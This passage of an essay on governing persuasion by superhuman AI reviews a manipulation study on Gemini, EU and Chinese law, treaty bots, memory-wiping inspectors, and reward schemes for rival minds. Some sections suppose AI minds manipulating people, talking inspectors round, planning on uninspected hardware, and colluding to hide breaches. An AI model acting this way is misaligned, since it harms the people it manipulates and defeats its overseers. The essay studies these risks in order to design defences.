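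A model can also try to manipulate people and fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told some copies of the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and gave others only the goal and told them not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards. The model manipulated when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. But the number of manipulative cues it used did not consistently predict its success, and the results differed between topics and countries. An inspector who counted signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, could therefore punish ineffective systems and miss effective ones.

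Akbulut and most of the other researchers work for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The company has added a threshold for powerful manipulative abilities to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) and describes this threshold as exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). A law that relied on such a threshold would be safer if someone other than the model's maker measured those abilities.

### What a court would need to see

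The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. To apply Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish three things:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the aim or the effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided;
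- the decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The effect alone is enough to break the rule, so nobody has to prove what the mind intended. The European Commission's guidelines also cover systems that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone wanting them to.

The farmer would probably still lose her case. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. Her persuader fits that description well. A lawyer could argue that selecting the sentence most likely to stir her grief was a manipulative technique, but if she got a fair price, it would be hard to show significant harm. Experiments can't easily supply evidence of such harm because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers may not ethically cause participants real harm.

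Proving that she would otherwise have kept the land is also hard. Suppose that 20 of every 100 farmers who talk to the persuader sell, compared with 8 of every 100 who never hear from it. If the persuader discouraged nobody from selling, it caused 12 of the 20 sales, but no one can tell which 12. Each sale therefore has a 60% chance of being one the persuader caused. That would satisfy a court that asked only whether the persuader was more likely than not the cause, but not a court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

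China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address a different danger. The draft that the Chinese internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. It prohibited leading users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps, and required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Rules like these would fit the case of the widower, whose assistant exploits his loneliness. They would do little for the farmer if the AI persuading her presented itself as a machine and discussed only wheat prices, or if selling was a reasonable decision.

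Older consumer law has had some success against visible tricks. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime service without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Officials could show a judge the screens, but a superhuman mind's conversation with the farmer might contain nothing comparable to show.

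Punishment is another difficulty. Under the AI Act, a banned practice can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives the company a reason to restrain its model, but a mind with no owner might have nothing to pay with. Bostrom and Shulman add that threats against individuals would not deter groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. The law might instead have to target the group's goals or whoever created the group.

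### Treaty bots and inspectors that forget

If human courts can't keep up, people could ask digital minds to enforce the rules. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AIs that two parties build to enforce an agreement between them. Such a bot could apply rules that call for judgement, including rules too vague for an ordinary contract. For many purposes, it would need at least human-level intelligence.

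Both parties have to trust the bot. They could build it together and make its workings clear to both, but this fails if one can hide a function that the other can't find, as a superhuman mind could when working with humans. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one could inspect it. That makes a hidden function less likely, but it fails if the less capable party can't build a good enough bot. A superhuman mind inspecting the humans' design could also find an accidental flaw, say nothing, accept the bot and use the flaw later.

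A treaty bot could also work too well. Bostrom and Shulman note that exact copies of a committed enforcer could uphold a treaty permanently, whether it protects a minority or a tyrant. If the islanders agreed on a bad rule in the first year of contact, they might never be able to repeal it. The bot should therefore enforce the rule's expiry date as strictly as the rule itself.

Inspection raises a privacy problem, because a mind's records would contain what the widower and thousands of others had told it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital inspector with full access to a private computer. The inspector would look for crimes, report only whether it had found any, and discard its memory of everything else. Its source code could be open so that everyone could verify how it worked.

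Such an inspector could read every draft that the farmer's persuader had rejected, which no outside observer of the conversation could do. But several things could go wrong:

- If the inspector is a trained neural network, people could read all of its code and still not understand how it reaches a verdict.
- A persuader good enough to worry the authorities might leave records that talk the inspector round.
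- A one-word verdict gives the accused nothing to answer. An appeal would need sealed copies of the records and a second inspector, preferably from another maker.
- The mind might do its planning on a computer that nobody inspects.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that, to deal with hidden computers, society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a digital mind, including privately owned machines. That is a lot of surveillance to accept to protect people's minds. They also expect that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

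### Setting the minds to watch each other

A rival superhuman mind might spot manipulation that no human would, and might have a good reason to report it. If two minds want the farmer's land, each gains by showing her what the other has left out. The authorities could also pay a reward for exposing a breach.

The reward would have to be worth more than staying silent. Suppose two minds each gain 1 unit a year by keeping quiet about the other's manipulation, and each year there is a 5% chance that the arrangement will end anyway. Silence is then worth about 1/0.05, or 20 units, to each of them, so a reward of 10 would be too small to persuade either to report the other.

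Secrets are harder to keep in larger groups, but only if the members decide separately whether to talk. If each of ten minds independently has a 10% chance of talking in a given year, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If the ten are copies of one program and all decide alike, the chance is still 10%. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to make coordination easier in general, which would help cartels as well as their regulators. Two minds that didn't trust each other could build a treaty bot to punish whichever spoke to the humans first.

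Even an honest rival that accuses another mind of manipulating the farmer is making a superhuman attempt to change her mind, and its accusation may be false. The authorities should therefore pay only for evidence that people can check, although some of the worst manipulation would leave none. Such evidence could include a record showing that the persuader had drafted an equally confident letter telling her to keep the land.

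### Why a stronger mind might comply anyway

Enforcement would be much easier if most superhuman minds wanted to keep the rule, ideally because they cared about people's independence. A mind with such values would respect that independence even when nobody could catch it doing otherwise, and Anthropic hopes Claude will have them. But people would have trouble telling such a mind from one that was waiting for a chance to break the rule, and even a sincere mind might misjudge what independence requires.

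Reciprocity works between parties that need each other. At first, humans would have plenty to offer digital minds, including legal recognition and the computers they run on. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AIs so that people can compensate them later for restrictions imposed for safety. As the minds come to need humans less, this motive weakens, but following the rule may also require them to give up relatively less. Bostrom and Shulman consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that benefit from them enormously, and the rest to humans. From a strictly utilitarian viewpoint, this is almost as good as giving those minds everything, and by ordinary human standards it may be over 90% as good as humans keeping everything. A mind that valued humans even slightly might leave them alone because doing so would require giving up so little. The argument does not apply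 to a mind whose business is selling to humans, because obeying a limit on persuasion could cost it most of its income.

A mind that deals with many people has more reason to protect its reputation. Anthropic argues that because Claude talks to so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. A mind with ten million customers has more to lose from being caught than a travelling salesman who never sees the same farmer twice. But people can only punish what they discover, so concern for reputation discourages lies about wheat prices more than it discourages skilful manipulation of a farmer's grief for his dead father.

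A superhuman mind might also fear minds stronger than itself. Bostrom and Shulman argue similarly that humans have prudential as well as moral reasons to treat early AIs well, because later or distant civilisations of advanced digital minds may judge humans by how they treated them. A superhuman mind that isn't sure of being the strongest could reason the same way, and treat humans as it hopes its own superiors will treat it. The argument is speculative, since those superiors may never appear, or may not care. It also gives little guidance on which rule to keep, since a mind could be kind to the islanders by its own standards and still talk them out of their religion.

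### Rules that a simple machine can check

Some rules do not require the enforcer to understand what the mind is doing, but others that match the harm more closely are much harder to apply.

| Rule | What the enforcer has to check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact only through a registered gateway | Whether messages arrive any other way | Persuasion through the gateway, or through a human who repeats it |
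| A limit on words per day | A count | A few very well-chosen words |
| A verified sender on every message | A digital signature | A persuader that is open about who it is |
| No hidden aims | What the mind wants | Persuasion towards an aim it has announced |
| No argument the mind would have made just as strongly if it were false | What the mind would have said if the facts had been different | Honest arguments that change people more than they would like |

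People could write a short program that enforces much of the first three rules, and they could read every line of it. This partly solves the problem with treaty bots, because the weaker party can build an adequate bot if it only has to count words. The superhuman mind could still look for flaws, but a short program has less room for them. The contest with coached debaters suggested that even crude limits can make a difference.

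Simple rules also restrict harmless conduct. A daily word limit could cut off a digital doctor halfway through explaining an operation, and an exception for doctors would give salesmen a reason to pose as doctors.

Road law has a similar problem and uses both precise and broad rules. A speed limit is easy to enforce, but it catches some drivers who endanger nobody and misses some slow, careless ones. The offence of careless driving covers more dangerous behaviour, but courts usually apply it only after something has gone wrong. A law on superhuman persuasion could likewise combine fixed limits on channels, volume and identity with a broader ban on manipulation, which courts would apply with help from inspectors and rival minds. The ban would catch only some offenders, so people would have to rely mostly on the minds' own restraint when the persuasion is open and truthful.

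The islanders get almost no benefit from laws against manipulation, but they would benefit quite a bit from the simple rules. They would need only a clock and someone to listen to find out whether the digital composers were playing at noon.
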